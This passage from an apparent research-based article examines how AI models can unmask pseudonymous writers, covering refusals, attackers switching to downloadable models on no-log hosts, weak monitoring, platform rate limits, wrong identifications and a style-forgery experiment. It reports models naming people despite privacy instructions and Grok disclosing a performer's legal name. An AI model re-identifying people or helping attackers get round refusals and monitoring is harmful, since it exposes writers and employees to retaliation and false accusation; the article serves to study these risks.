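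Anthropic's refusals hinder an attacker more when the attack relies on a model's memory, because Fable 5.2 recognized far more writers than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only downloadable model that Desai and colleagues asked to name human authors. Downloadable models have been improving too, so this gap may not last, but for now the refusals would deny such an attacker the best tool.

An attacker who downloads a model may still rely on other companies' services. Every agent in Wen and Li's experiments that searched the web used the same commercial search service, and such a service could monitor for misuse. Many people would also rent a large model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. Desai and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only on hosts that keep no data, to protect the reviewers, but an attacker using the same hosts would also leave no record.

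The most likely attacker in a staff survey is a manager who is annoyed by a comment and has a chatbot open. If the chatbot refuses, he may drop the idea, and if he asks through a company account, the request may leave a record that could matter in a later dispute. Safeguards could do the most good against this kind of casual attacker, even if a skilled one would get past them. There is little evidence for this, because nobody seems to have measured how many people give up after a refusal. Monitoring is also unlikely to flag a single question that looks like thousands of innocent ones.

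Some harm happens before monitoring can help. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that in early 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok disclosed the legal name and address of someone who worked under a stage name. The person said other AI programs had since spread the information. Closing an account afterward would not have retracted the information. Daniel Paleka, one of Lermen's co-authors, told CyberScoop that he doesn't generally want AI to limit its users but considers de-anonymization an exception.

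Wen and Li want safety testing before release to explicitly include re-identification, and they designed their interviews so that testers can rerun the same test on each new model. The results so far suggest that such a test should cover every product through which people can reach the model, since refusals differed so much between Claude Code and the API. They also suggest counting names that appear only in the search log and measuring how much ordinary work the safeguards prevent.

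### What platforms can do

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites hosting people's posts limit how quickly programs can fetch users' data, detect automated copying, and restrict bulk downloads. These measures work against attackers who need a long list of candidates. If a forum with 89,000 active accounts, as many as in the Hacker News experiment, let each visitor read 500 users' histories a day, one visitor would need about six months to copy them all. The limit would not slow a stalker who already has one account in mind and needs to read only that history.

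Limits on collecting posts also do not protect posts that others have already copied, and they hinder people who have good reasons to collect them. For example, the studies of Reddit and Hacker News that revealed these risks depended on gathering thousands of users' comments.

Platforms can decide whether AI companies may train on their users' posts. Models seldom recognize people whose writing was not in their training data, so a model trained without a forum's posts would probably recognize few of its users. Excluding new posts from training would protect new accounts more than old ones, whose posts may already have been used to train existing models.

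The alternative is to leave the problem to users, who can avoid posting personal details and change accounts often. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told CyberScoop that people who want to stay pseudonymous "shouldn't all need to be experts" in evading a determined investigator.

### When a model names the wrong person

Most safeguards aim to prevent correct identifications, but a wrong one can make someone lose their job. Privacy instructions do not remove this danger. In Wen and Li's test, the models named someone in 727 answers despite the instruction. The models' accuracy implies that about 370 of those answers included the right name, so roughly half named only people who had nothing to do with the interview.

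Refusals by the best models could lead to more wrong accusations if they push attackers toward worse models. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in about 3 of every 1,000 answers, compared with 4 for Opus 5.5, 33 for Gemini 4 Argon and 51 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A manager who turned to DeepSeek after Claude refused would be less likely to find the writer and far more likely to receive a confident false name. The risk of a false accusation is smaller when the model can search the web, because the best downloadable models were then right about nine times in ten when they were confident.

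A forger might also cause a wrong identification on purpose. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, had it write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the account's owner for 45% of the 166 accounts that it both said it knew and had recognized from real comments. It never did so for the 149 accounts it neither knew nor recognized. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so the test doesn't show that another model or a person would be fooled. Still, the results suggest that someone could write an unsigned insult in a well-known writer's style and have a model attribute it to her, which is a reason to doubt such attributions.

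One of Anthropic's rules could help people who are wrongly accused at work. Customers who use its models to recommend disciplining or dismissing an employee must first have a qualified person review the recommendation, and must tell the employee that AI was involved. An employee who learns that a chatbot attributed an anonymous comment to her can dispute the evidence. The rule binds only Anthropic's customers, and it does not help an employee whose manager hides the chatbot's use.
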